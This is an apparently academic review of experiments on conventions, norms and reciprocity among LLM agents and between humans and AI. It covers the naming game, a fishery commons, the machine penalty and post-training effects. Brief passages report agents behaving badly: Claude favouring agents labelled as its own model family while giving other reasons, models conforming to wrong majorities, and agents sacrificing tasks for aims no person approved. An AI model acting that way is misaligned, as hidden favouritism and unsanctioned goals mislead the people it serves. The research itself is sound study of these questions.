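A focal point lets players agree on the first attempt. When nothing stands out, they can reach agreement by trial and error, and the result may become a convention. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied this process in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* using the naming game, a standard model of how a community settles on one name for something.

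1. A program pairs two agents at random from a group of 24.
2. Each agent sees ten letters in shuffled order and a record of its last five games, including its partners' choices and its own points.
3. Each agent chooses a letter. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50.
4. The program adds the result to both agents' records and draws another pair.

The agents are told to maximise their own points, but not that they belong to a group, and they receive no reward for group-wide agreement. Still, groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round of play across the population. Groups running Llama 2, the oldest model tested, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

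Any letter would have worked equally well, but groups settled on some far more often than others, partly because individual agents tended to choose certain letters. When the full alphabet was available, for example, agents overwhelmingly chose A first, and their groups settled on it.

A group could also develop a preference that its members did not start with. Ashery and colleagues showed how this happened among Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M. In their first game, agents chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, a difference from half that chance could explain. Agents usually repeated a letter that had matched and switched after a failure, so their choices in the second game were still balanced overall. An imbalance appeared in the third game, most clearly among agents that had failed twice.

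| First game | Second game | Chose M in the third game |
|---|---|---|
| Played Q, partner played M | Played M, partner played Q | 54.9% |
| Played M, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | 84.8% |

The two histories are the same except that Q and M are swapped. The agents chose M 54.9 per cent of the time after the first history and 84.8 per cent after the second. If they had treated the letters alike, the second figure would have been 45.1 per cent. Across all the likely histories, M's share in the third game rose to 56.3 per cent. Agents then matched on M more often, which gave them more reason to keep choosing it. Testing a single agent's first choice would not have revealed any of these effects.

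Once a group had agreed, the researchers added agents that always chose the other letter. Earlier experiments with people suggest that a committed minority of about 25 per cent can overturn a convention. Among models, the required share ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent with Llama 2. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their weaker convention without any committed agents.

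The experiment shows that models can build a convention from their own interactions. Social norms also have to hold when someone would rather break them, which the experiment doesn't test because no model gains by choosing a different letter from the others.

### Sharing a fishery

When agents fish from a common lake, each benefits from a large catch, but if all of them take too much, the fish run out. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built a simulated fishery and did not tell the agents how their effort affected their catch or how quickly the fish recovered. Most earlier experiments gave models this information, so a model could calculate a sustainable catch or reproduce the answer from its training text.

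After each round of fishing, the number of new fish depends on how many remain:

new fish = r × R × (1 − R/K).

Here R is the remaining stock, K is the most fish the lake can hold and r is the growth rate. If the lake can hold 100 units and 50 remain, a growth rate of 0.2 adds 5 units and a rate of 0.6 adds 15. With 10 units left, the 0.2 rate adds 1.8. The researchers used these two rates to create harsh and rich environments.

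In every round, agents chose how hard to fish and ate a fixed amount. They could also give up some of their own wealth to punish another agent, and they saw how some of the others had fared. Finally, each agent proposed a one-sentence rule for the group, and they voted on which to adopt. Everyone saw the winning rule in the next round. A run ended when the stock collapsed, an agent starved or 50 rounds had passed, so a group could fail by fishing too little as well as too much.

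DeepSeek-R1 did best in the rich environment, often reaching 50 rounds. It quickly adjusted the group's fishing target and later raised it carefully. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o adopted more cautious rules and typically lasted about 30 rounds. In the harsh environment, these three larger models lasted longer when they started with altruistic instructions such as "Preserve the lake for future generations". Smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting instructions.

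Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the system to find out which ones helped. With neither voting nor information about other agents' success, groups of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B agents survived an average of 16.2 rounds. Information about others' success alone raised this only to 17.6, while voting alone raised it to 27.1. The average of 21.0 across all four versions implies that groups with both features lasted about 23 rounds.

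Learning from successful neighbours is closer than voting is to how people pick up unwritten norms, but it can spread overfishing, because an agent that overfishes looks successful until the stock falls. Voting turns a norm into a written instruction that every agent receives, so the result is better evidence that models can govern themselves with explicit rules than that they can form tacit ones. Voting did not help every model equally. GPT-4o groups that could only vote lasted 16.7 rounds on average, compared with 32.3 for the other two models.

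### When a regularity is a norm

Agents in the naming game and the fishery came to behave alike, but similar behaviour is not always a norm. Animals in a dry landscape may all drink at one water hole only because there is no other water. Anagnou and Salge therefore propose three tests of whether a group has a norm, adapted from a definition that Evan Westra and colleagues developed for animals.

- **Regularity:** members' behaviour becomes less varied.
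- **Social maintenance:** members' reactions to each other keep the pattern going, or did so earlier in the same group. Researchers can check by removing the members' means of rewarding and punishing each other.
- **Multiple outcomes:** other groups in similar conditions settle on different patterns.

Social maintenance requires a stake, something that an agent acts as if it cares about and that others can improve or damage. Anagnou and Salge leave open whether the agent has feelings or beliefs about what others think, so that they don't miss norms that machines sustain differently from people.

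The test of multiple outcomes excludes patterns that social pressure would produce everywhere. High-speed trading firms, for instance, keep investing in faster connections because their rivals do, but this pattern fails the test because every such market moves towards the fastest speed that technology allows. Crop-sharing contracts in India pass it. In a survey of more than 300 villages, almost everyone within a village divided the harvest on the same terms, but the terms differed even between villages with similar soil and rainfall, so the environment alone did not determine them.

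Anagnou and Salge first apply the tests to *Conformity in Large Language Models*, in which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. The prompt shows several participants giving the same wrong answer to a question that the model can answer correctly on its own, and the model often gives the wrong answer too. This produces a regularity, but the other participants are only lines in the prompt, so they cannot react to what the model does. The pattern therefore fails the test of social maintenance, even if the model learned to conform from writing by people who did face disapproval.

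The naming game does better on these tests. Agents converge on a letter, their choices raise or lower each other's scores, and different runs settle on different letters. Anagnou and Salge conclude that the result is a norm, although it passes the last test only weakly because some letters win so often. Their definition is broader than Bicchieri's because it does not require anyone to think that others ought to use the letter. The program also takes 50 points from both players when their letters don't match, including the one who followed the convention. That player bears a cost without necessarily punishing anyone, like a driver who swerves to avoid someone on the wrong side of the road.

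Group size can change whether a pattern passes the test of multiple outcomes. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can strengthen a model's individual preference, create a new one or reverse it. Above a certain size, every group that starts in the same conditions and reaches agreement chooses the same word, so the pattern no longer passes the test. According to Anagnou and Salge, that size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words. The largest groups were simulated from the models' recorded choice probabilities.

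In practice, it may be hard to tell whether another outcome is impossible or merely rare. Suppose that a group chooses M in 95 per cent of runs. The chance of seeing at least one other result in ten runs is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40,

and in 40 runs it is 0.87. A researcher who stopped after ten runs would more often than not conclude, wrongly, that M was inevitable.

Agents in larger groups may be no freer to disagree with the majority. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly agents followed the majority in groups of 20 to 500. As groups of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini agents grew, the majority's influence stayed about the same or increased slightly, while the models' own leanings tended to matter less.

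### Who decides what matters

Anagnou and Salge's main objection to the naming game is that the prompt gives agents their stake in coordinating. It tells them that matching earns a reward, that failing to match brings a punishment, and that they should maximise their points. Given those instructions, convergence is largely what formal models of conventions predict. The same objection applies to the donor game. Gupta and colleagues hid the relationship between effort and catch, but still gave their agents starting attitudes such as preserving the lake or maximising the catch.

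Experiments on people also use artificial payoffs, but Anagnou and Salge argue that researchers already know a good deal about what people care about outside the laboratory, such as money, friendship and reputation. Researchers know far less about what language models will treat as important when they aren't given payoffs. A company might instruct its purchasing agent to "get a good deal", while the agent's training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent. The norms that develop among many such agents will depend partly on how they weigh those aims.

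A model has what Anagnou and Salge call an emulated stake when it acts as though something matters because it learned patterns from people to whom it did matter, or because later training rewarded it for acting that way. Evolution and upbringing also shaped people's concern for their reputation, but other people keep reinforcing that concern. A model may keep acting as though its reputation matters even when nobody is present to approve or disapprove.

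The conformity experiments offer some evidence for this idea, since the prompt did not ask models to agree with the group. But a model might follow a majority because the majority is likely to be right, rather than to gain acceptance. Bito and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by using questions with no correct answer. Although no one could actually disapprove of the models' answers, five of the six models tested conformed more under social pressure, such as when votes were named instead of secret or when the other participants were colleagues they would keep working with.

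Emulated stakes could become real norms if agents had ways to reward and sanction each other. To test this, Anagnou and Salge propose comparing groups of models that have no explicit payoff with groups that receive one. They add that researchers should measure agents' actions rather than their promises. An agent that apologises after every sanction and then repeats the offence has learned to talk about the norm without following it. The measure of making amends in SCENE, the group-chat experiment, could not distinguish such an agent from one that follows the norm.

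### How agents treat each other at work

Some recent experiments come closer to what Anagnou and Salge ask for, because they give a model ordinary work and a chance to be considerate without being asked. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) studied GPT-5.5, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven settings. The researchers, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, looked for welfare regard, meaning consideration for another's good for its own sake. They could observe only whether behaviour was consistent with such concern, and it is disputed whether models have any welfare to protect.

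| Model's role | Situation | Some of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | A reviewer insults an agent working under the model | Claude comforted the agent most often and Grok almost never did. No model reported the reviewer in more than 10% of trials |
| Coworker | Another agent cannot run its jobs unless the model gives up places in a queue | Grok gave up places most readily |
| Peer | An agent on a shared channel is struggling with a mathematical proof | Kimi offered the most emotional support. Gemini offered practical help in 29% of sessions |
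| Researcher | A user requests an experiment that might distress another model | When the experiment set impossible tasks, Claude gave the other model a way to leave in 29% of cases, GPT in 18% and Gemini in 2% |

Averaged over the seven settings, Claude showed apparent regard 38 per cent of the time and the other models 27 to 32 per cent. The models differed greatly in the forms of kindness they showed. Claude was more generous with comfort than with resources, while GPT was the opposite, so any ranking of the models depends on which forms researchers count.

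The models also behaved differently depending on their role. Taken together, Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted a struggling agent 43 per cent of the time when they were its manager but only 14 per cent when they were its peer. People often expect managers to look after their staff, so this fits the claim by Leibo and colleagues that models base their actions on what someone in their position would do. But the situations differed in more than role, since the managed agent had been insulted and the peer was stuck on a proof. In further tests, Claude was much more willing to help when the other agent expressed great distress, and less willing when helping meant neglecting more of its own work.

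Claude and Gemini favoured agents from their own model families, whereas Grok treated other Grok agents worse. To investigate Claude's favouritism, Cassel and colleagues changed the names of the agents it dealt with. In a purchasing task, Claude shared resources in 51 per cent of cases with GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, but in 15 per cent with Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. The agent's real identity had no significant effect. Claude usually explained that sharing was efficient, or that it refused in order to focus on its task, without mentioning the other agent's name.

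The experiment does not establish whether this is an unspoken norm of loyalty, because each model dealt with one other agent at a time and no group rewarded loyalty or punished its absence. By Anagnou and Salge's tests, it is better described as a tendency inherited from training. Cassel and colleagues also mention general helpfulness, imitation of human norms and an aversion to signs of distress as possible explanations for the apparent concern. They did not test whether an agent that received help would return it, and they suggest studying reciprocity and reputation in larger groups over longer periods.

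Agents can also make sacrifices for aims that no person has approved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside evaluator's report on an incident at OpenAI, describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. Cassel and colleagues caution that the agents may not have acted out of concern for others, because they might have regarded the whole group as themselves.

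## Testing whether people and AI systems reciprocate with each other

An AI system can return every favour and still fail to build a reciprocal relationship, because the person has to return favours too. Tests that pair a model with a copy of itself or with a fixed strategy cannot show whether people will reciprocate. In experiments, people often cooperate less with a machine than with another person, even when the machine behaves well. But some experiments have found no such gap, and it seems to depend on what people expect a machine to do and how clearly they can see what it has done.

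### The machine penalty

Researchers call this gap the machine penalty. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues define it by whether people believe their partner is a machine, even if that belief is false. For example, if participants cooperate in 60 per cent of rounds with a partner they believe is a person, and in 45 per cent with one that makes the same moves but that they believe is a machine, the penalty is 15 percentage points.

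In the prisoner's dilemma, people may defect on a machine because they expect it to defect, in which case cooperating would leave them with 0 points instead of 1. They may also defect because they expect it to cooperate, which lets them score 5 points instead of 3. A machine that reliably cooperates can reassure the first group, but it is also safer for the second group to exploit. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, 2025) cites experiments in which people were more willing to exploit a cooperative AI agent than a cooperative person. The same may happen on the road, where human drivers are more likely to deny right of way at a junction to an autonomous vehicle than to another human driver, according to *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024).

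People's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people varies by country, and incentives can remove it. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues found in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* that participants in the United States cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with people in two games that set self-interest against mutual benefit, while participants in Japan treated the two alike. Makovi and colleagues had nearly 2,000 people play a repeated game in which they paid into a common pool. Letting players either reward or punish each other increased cooperation with supposed machines, but the gap closed only when players could do both.

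### An early algorithm that needed to talk

Researchers built machines that cooperated with people before language models could hold a conversation. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) designed a learning algorithm for repeated games and let players send messages from a fixed list at the start of each round. The messages did not affect payoffs or bind players to any action. People use such signals routinely, but earlier game-playing algorithms could not produce or respond to them. To be useful, the algorithm's signals also had to match its later actions.

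With messages, the algorithm cooperated with people about as often as people cooperate with each other. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* reports that without messages, it often failed to cooperate with people but did substantially better with machines like itself. This was probably partly because people could not tell what its moves were meant to achieve.

*Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which participants cooperated more with bots than with human players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The bots lost this advantage when participants learned they were playing with bots.

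### Automatic steering and the end of turn-taking

A machine can also affect reciprocity between the people who use it. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, tested this on a miniature road wide enough for only one car. Over the internet, 150 pairs of participants drove small robot cars from opposite ends of the road, watching through onboard cameras. A driver who pulled off the road to let the other pass lost 75 per cent of their speed. Each pair played ten rounds. Drivers could earn up to $1.50 a round, and earned less the longer they took.

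One group of pairs drove manually, with only a warning when the cars came close. A second group had automatic braking, which stopped the car once and left the driver to decide what to do next. A third had automatic steering, which swerved the car off the road at the last moment if the driver had not, and a fourth had both systems. Half the pairs in each group could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

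An example shows why steering might matter more than braking. Suppose that a driver scores 10 points for a clear run, 6 for giving way and 0 for a collision. Drivers who take turns giving way average 8. Now suppose that when neither gives way, automatic steering prevents the collision but each driver loses 3 points. A driver who goes straight then scores 10 if the other gives way and 7 if not, while a driver who gives way scores 6. Going straight is better in both cases, so neither driver needs a favour from the other.

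With manual driving and no messages, one driver gave way to the other in 34.6 per cent of rounds. Automatic braking raised this to 48.6 per cent, and automatic steering cut it to 4.7 per cent. The table shows how often drivers took turns giving way.

| | Turn-taking without messages | Turn-taking with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
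| Both systems | 5.3% | 5.3% |

For drivers to start taking turns, one has to slow down and pull aside early enough for the other to notice. Drivers with automatic steering approached at high speed, and at least 96 per cent of the time they had not pulled aside before the warning. When players could send messages, they sent at least one 42.3 per cent of the time with manual driving but only 15.3 per cent of the time with automatic steering, and the cars had often passed each other before the message could arrive.

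This behaviour made financial sense, because drivers with automatic steering earned more than any other group, including pairs who successfully took turns. The pairs with both systems are more revealing, because their cars stopped, slowed and then swerved, which made going straight more costly than giving way. These pairs could have earned the most by taking turns but rarely did, even when they could send messages.

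In a further test, 15 pairs drove with automatic steering for five rounds and then manually for five. The researchers told both drivers about the change, but the drivers did not give way significantly more often, and their speed and messaging hardly changed. Pairs who switched from manual to automatic steering adapted quickly. Shirado and colleagues suggest that automatic steering had changed both the drivers' incentives and what they expected of each other, and that people need time to rebuild a tacit agreement. These pairs had no earlier favours to return, and each driver had seen the other come straight at them for five rounds.

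Five rounds may have been too few for reciprocity to recover. Even pairs who drove manually throughout and could send messages took turns in only about a quarter of rounds. The researchers also compared the 15 pairs with a projection of what they would have done if the steering had stayed on. The result therefore shows that reciprocity did not recover quickly, but it does not show that the damage was permanent.

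The experiment used simple automation, not a language model, and the steering system could not offer or return a favour. Agents that settle small conflicts for their users might similarly remove occasions for people to learn to rely on each other. But language models could also ask, thank or apologise on a user's behalf, so the result may not apply to them.

### Selfish, generous and fair agents

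Wang and colleagues had students at Chinese universities play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with other students or with agents running GPT-4, changing partners every round. Each player sent two messages before choosing. Each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 80 and the other 10. The researchers converted the points into money. In the main version, they told the students whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines".

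The agents differed only in a short description of their character. Cooperative agents aimed to maximise both players' points, while selfish agents cared only about their own. Fair agents also wanted to maximise their own points, but they valued fairness and cared about their partner, though less than about themselves. No agent was told to make, keep or break promises.

| Partner | Pairs that agreed to cooperate | Partner broke the agreement | Participant broke the agreement | Participant's cooperation, compared with human partners |
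|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 75.5% | 45.2% | 45.2% | – |
| Fair agent | 87.5% | 9.6% | 56.8% | 3.8 points lower |
| Cooperative agent | 81.1% | 0% | 68.2% | 16.9 points lower |
| Selfish agent | 79.7% | 71.7% | 79.2% | 26.5 points lower |

Cooperative agents never broke an agreement, but participants broke more than two thirds of the agreements they made with them. A participant gained 10 points, worth 0.60 yuan, by defecting on a cooperative agent. People who had met several agents that all kept their word were unlikely to have defected out of fear of betrayal, so many participants were probably taking advantage of the agents.

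Fair agents did almost as well as people at drawing out cooperation, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. They broke few agreements. Over ten rounds, a participant could expect to experience

10 × 0.875 × 0.096 = 0.84

broken promises, or slightly less than one. Across all three types of agent, participants cooperated most with agents that broke promises occasionally, less with those that never did, and least with those that did so often.

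Wang and colleagues explain this by strong reciprocity, a willingness to cooperate combined with a readiness to stop when others do not. Experts who read the fair agents' reasoning thought the agents broke promises mainly to avoid risk or an unequal result. Participants rated cooperative agents as more trustworthy but less intelligent than fair ones. In the statistical model, perceived intelligence predicted cooperation with agents, but perceived trustworthiness did not. An agent that sometimes protects itself may seem to cooperate by choice, rather than out of naivety like one that always gives in.

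Beliefs about other participants were the best predictor of cooperation. Those who played with fair agents expected high cooperation from others in the same position. Among those who played with cooperative agents, some expected others to return the generosity and some expected them to exploit it. In Bicchieri's terms, participants shared an empirical expectation about how people treat a fair agent but not about how they treat a generous one.

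The experiment does not establish that broken promises made people more cooperative, because fair agents also wrote different messages and reached more agreements. Partners changed every round, so a fair agent could not retaliate against an uncooperative partner, and any deterrent effect had to come from people's experience with earlier agents. Location may also have mattered, since the students who met fair agents were in Xi'an and those who met the other three kinds of partner were in Kunming. A stronger test would keep the messages the same and randomly vary how often the agent broke its word.

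Fair agents also may not remove the machine penalty completely. The confidence interval ranges from 5.4 points more cooperation with fair agents than with people to 13.1 points less, so a substantial penalty remains possible. In a second version, where participants knew only that their partners might be machines or humans, the difference between fair and cooperative agents shrank to 4.1 points and was no longer significant. People may exploit generosity more readily when they are certain it comes from a machine, but the students in the two versions were also in different cities, which might explain the change.

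### Agents that copy people

If unconditional generosity invites exploitation, an agent might do better to make its cooperation depend on its partner's. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) compares the two policies in a computer simulation. No people took part, although a Michigan State University announcement describes the players as human. The simulated players had a fixed probability of cooperating, and those that earned more left more descendants over thousands of generations.

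In each game, five players decide whether to pay 1 unit into a pool. The pool grows by a factor of r and everyone receives an equal share, so a player who pays in gets back r/5 of their unit. Paying in is therefore worthwhile only if r is at least 5. Hintze and Adami replaced a proportion ρ of a player's four partners with AI agents.

Agents that always paid in did not change the players' behaviour. Players receive a share of what these agents contribute whether or not they pay in themselves, so the threshold stays at 5. Letting players control the agents did not help either, because players evolved to make the agents generous while keeping their own money.

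Agents that copied the player did make a difference. With these agents, a player who pays in also brings in 4ρ further units on average. The return on paying in is then r(1 + 4ρ)/5, which covers the cost when

r ≥ 5/(1 + 4ρ).

The threshold falls from 5 to 2.5 if a quarter of the partners are copying agents, to about 1.67 if half are, and to 1 if all are. In that last case, the dilemma disappears because nobody can benefit from contributions without making one.

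The simulation gives a clear reason why conditional cooperation should work better, but it makes the agents' task easy by letting them act on the player's probability of cooperating as if they already knew it. Real agents would have to infer that probability from past behaviour, and people would have to notice that the agents were responding to them. Someone would also have to pay for what the agents contribute.

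In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), 1,024 people in 64 networks played a similar game, and simple bots raised cooperation by intervening in who was connected to whom.

### When people know that an AI is deciding

People with a human partner may still face an AI system's decision if the partner has let it choose. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) studied this with 3,552 people in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. Petrova (2026) explains in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* that the experiment used five kinds of one-off two-player game, including the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. In each match, one player either could or had to let ChatGPT decide. Both people received the resulting money, and the researchers varied whether the other player knew about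 ChatGPT's role.

Participants who knew that ChatGPT was deciding were less fair, trusting, trustworthy and cooperative, and they coordinated less well. They expected it to be selfish, but it usually chose what was best for both players together, so most of the loss came from people's caution. The exception was a game in which both players had to name the same item, such as a planet, from a list. ChatGPT seldom chose the popular answer, a weakness that also appeared in the later tests of focal points.

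Participants who were unsure whether they faced a person or an AI system behaved as they did with people. Players delegated their decision to ChatGPT about 40 per cent of the time, and more often when their partner would not find out. Partners did not respond better when ChatGPT was adapted to its user's personality. A person who openly delegates a decision may therefore lose goodwill even if the AI system treats the partner generously.

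*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports a different result in groups. Three people and one bot played ten rounds, each starting every round with 100 tokens. The program multiplied whatever they put into a shared account by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four. Some participants believed the fourth member was human, and others knew it was an AI. The bot either always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. After each round, participants saw only the group's total contribution.

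The 236 participants included in the analysis gave about 40 to 50 tokens at first and 30 to 40 by the end, whatever they believed about the fourth member. Contributions under the two labels differed by an estimated 0.4 tokens. Because a small study can miss a real difference, Mutzner and colleagues also tested for and ruled out a difference of 5 tokens or more in either direction. They chose this limit after registering their plan. Participants gave more when the others had given more in the previous round, to about the same degree under both labels. When they later played a single prisoner's dilemma with a supposed member of the group, the label again made no significant difference.

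Participants also gave about as much with a bot that contributed everything as with one that contributed nothing, probably because its tokens were hard to distinguish within the group's total. If people could hardly tell what the bot was doing, its label gave them little reason to treat the group differently. The experiment shows that people respond to a group's overall conduct even when one member is an AI, but not that they would return a favour from an AI member they could identify.

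### When other people may be using AI

A third experiment helps explain the disagreement. At the University of Bonn, Atella-Suri and Kube studied people who could not use AI themselves but knew that others in their group might. They compared 80 such participants with 81 in groups where no one could use AI. Participants in both conditions made their own decisions, and all the other group members were human.

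In the first game, four players each had 20 tokens, and every token paid into a common pool returned 0.4 to each of them. Average contributions were 9.53 tokens when nobody could use AI and 7.39 when others might use it, a fall of 22 per cent. In the second game, which rewarded coordination, each player chose how many of 20 hours to put into a joint project, and the lowest contribution determined what everyone earned from it. Each player earned 32 coins if all four put in 20 hours, but if one put in only 10, the other three earned 16 each.

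In this second game, average effort fell by 18 per cent, from 12.62 hours to 10.4, when others might use AI. Atella-Suri and Kube had expected effort to rise, because sound advice would direct everyone towards the outcome that was best for all. Participants expected less effort from the others and felt less close to group members who might use AI.

Participants stated what they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. About as many as before said they would give more when others gave more (80 per cent, compared with 73 per cent), but their contributions rose less steeply. In the first game, participants' expectations of what others would give hardly changed, but their estimates of what others considered appropriate fell from 8.64 tokens to 6.61. The possibility of AI use had weakened this normative expectation, which Bicchieri treats as a separate condition for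 a norm.

Whether people were right to expect worse conduct depends on the model. When asked for advice on the first game 100 times, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 cases. Gemini 3 Fast did so in 43 and recommended contributing everything in 54. In the coordination game, ChatGPT usually recommended no effort and Gemini full effort. Atella-Suri and Kube describe another experiment in which people saw AI-assisted partners as more competitive and less warm, but overall cooperation did not change significantly.

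The three experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Dvorak and colleagues | Atella-Suri and Kube | Mutzner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | One person | Three people | Two people and a bot |
| Role of AI | Decides for the partner | Others may consult it | One member has the label "AI" |
| Length | One-off games | One-off games | Ten rounds |
| Information about others | Whether ChatGPT decided | Whether others may use AI | Group total after each round |
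| Result | Less cooperation when people knew | Less cooperation | No meaningful difference |

The number of possible AI players may best explain why the label made no difference in the third experiment. Mutzner and colleagues note that their groups always had a human majority, whereas Makovi and colleagues found a penalty when participants believed all their partners were machines. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT decided for the only partner, and in Bonn any of the other three players might have been using AI. Group play alone cannot explain the result, because the Bonn participants also played in groups. Repetition could matter because people who see what their group does no longer have to guess, but contributions in the two conditions were already similar in the first round, before anyone had seen a result.

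Chance may also explain some of the difference. The spread of contributions in the Bonn data is compatible with an effect anywhere from about zero to 4.4 tokens out of 20. An effect of less than one token would fit both that range and the limit that Mutzner and colleagues set. Researchers could test the competing explanations by varying the number of AI members and showing some groups what each member contributed.

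People can also misjudge how much AI agents will contribute to a group. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, groups succeeded more often when participants let artificial agents play for them, but participants in mixed groups wrongly believed that the agents would contribute less than people would.

### Different rules for different relationships

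What people owe each other depends on their relationship. Participants in NormReact, for example, expected friends to confront someone over an offence that strangers would ignore. People may think that they owe a favour to a colleague but not to a tool, and an AI system can resemble either. In Mutzner and colleagues' experiment, participants who played with an AI as the fourth member considered it trustworthy and part of the team, but more a tool than a teammate. Most would not have blamed it for a failure. Compared with participants who believed the fourth member was human, those who played with the AI agreed slightly less strongly that they had adjusted their behaviour to what the rest of the group expected.

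Wang and colleagues found a similar difference between knowing a norm and feeling bound by it. Among participants who expected about half of the others to cooperate, those with human partners cooperated more than those with fair or cooperative agents. The contrast between the United States and Japan suggests that the role people give machines also varies by country. Developers therefore cannot assume that people will feel obliged to return a favour just because an agent has behaved as a good colleague would.

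These experiments mostly involved anonymous partners and short games, which leave little room for a relationship to develop. A more direct test would introduce the same agent to some participants as their assistant, to others as a colleague and to others as a negotiator for someone else. The agent would do each participant the same unrequested favour, and participants could then return it by giving up something of their own. If participants returned the favour to the colleague but not to the assistant, the relationship would explain the difference, since the agent had behaved the same way towards both groups.

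## Finding out what training contributes

The experiments so far have tested finished models, so they cannot show whether a model's behavior comes from the text it first learned to predict or from later training, called post-training. Researchers can separate the two by testing a model before and after each stage of training. In small open models, post-training has tended to make cooperation more fragile when agents can see a long record of past rounds. It has also made models worse at predicting what people do. But the effects differ greatly between models, and training aimed at cooperation can increase it.

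### Before and after each stage

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. Some developers release several checkpoints of the same model. If all of them play the same games under the same instructions, any differences in how they play should come from the training between checkpoints.

In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for seven families of open models with up to 8 billion weights. They tested 21 checkpoints, three from each family, consisting of the base model, a version trained on demonstrations of good answers, and a later version trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each checkpoint played one another in seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds. The prompts stated that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round, but not when the game would end. The agents could see the previous two rounds in one set of games and the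 previous forty in another.

The table shows how cooperation changed with the longer record, averaged over the six games in which players had two options.

| Checkpoint | Forty visible rounds instead of two | Families in which cooperation fell |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −1.2 points | 2 of 7 |
| After demonstrations | −8.1 points | 7 of 7 |
| After preferences or rewards | −10.9 points | 7 of 7 |

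Most of the change had already appeared after the demonstrations. The further drop of 2.8 points is small enough to be due to chance.

A longer record gives agents more evidence about their partners, so it is not obvious why it should hurt. Liu and colleagues suggest a feedback effect, in which an agent that answers defection with defection changes what its partner sees next. A simple example shows how strong this can be. Suppose that two copies of a model look only at each other's last move, and cooperate with probability p after cooperation and q after defection. Their long-run cooperation rate x satisfies

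x = px + q(1 − x), so x = q/(1 − p + q).

With p = 0.95 and q = 0.2, they cooperate 80 per cent of the time. If q falls to 0.05, they cooperate only 50 per cent of the time, although each still returns cooperation as reliably as before. The reciprocity index rises from 75 to 90. A model can therefore reciprocate more strictly and cooperate less as a result.

In these games, each checkpoint helped create the history it responded to. To remove this difference, the researchers gave the demonstration-trained and later checkpoints the same saved records from a public goods game, in which players decide whether to pay into a common pool, and compared their choices with those they made when the records were hidden. When the prompt said that the game would probably continue, seeing the records lowered contributions by 16 points at the demonstration-trained checkpoints and 22 at the later ones. When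 it said that this was the last round, the figures were 16 and 12. The model families varied too much to establish that the later checkpoints really respond more strongly in the first case and less strongly in the second. But the models responded to the records even in the last round, when a player interested only in its own earnings would ignore them because keeping the money pays better whatever the others have done.

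The effect of the later training differed between one-off questions and repeated play. When asked for a single decision in the public goods game, the later checkpoints contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than the demonstration-trained ones, but in repeated play with forty visible rounds they contributed slightly less often. The same shift appeared in all seven families in the volunteer's dilemma, where one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone and each player would rather someone else volunteered.

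### What the base models were doing

In the public goods game, each player has one unit to keep or contribute. Every player receives a fixed fraction of each contributed unit, so a contributor gets part of their own unit back and loses the rest. The researchers varied this loss from 0.2 to 0.6 of a unit. With forty visible rounds, the average contribution rates were as follows.

| Loss from contributing | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
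|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.8% | 58.6% | 57.1% | 57.2% |
| After demonstrations | 43.2% | 38.6% | 35.4% | 33.7% |
| After preferences or rewards | 42.2% | 38.7% | 35.6% | 31.4% |

The base models look more cooperative, and their behavior hardly changes when contributing becomes three times as costly. A player committed to cooperation would behave this way, but so would one that decided by tossing a coin. The results for each family, averaged over the four costs, show that neither description fits the average.

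| Family | Base | After demonstrations | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 100% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 99% | 36% | 4% |
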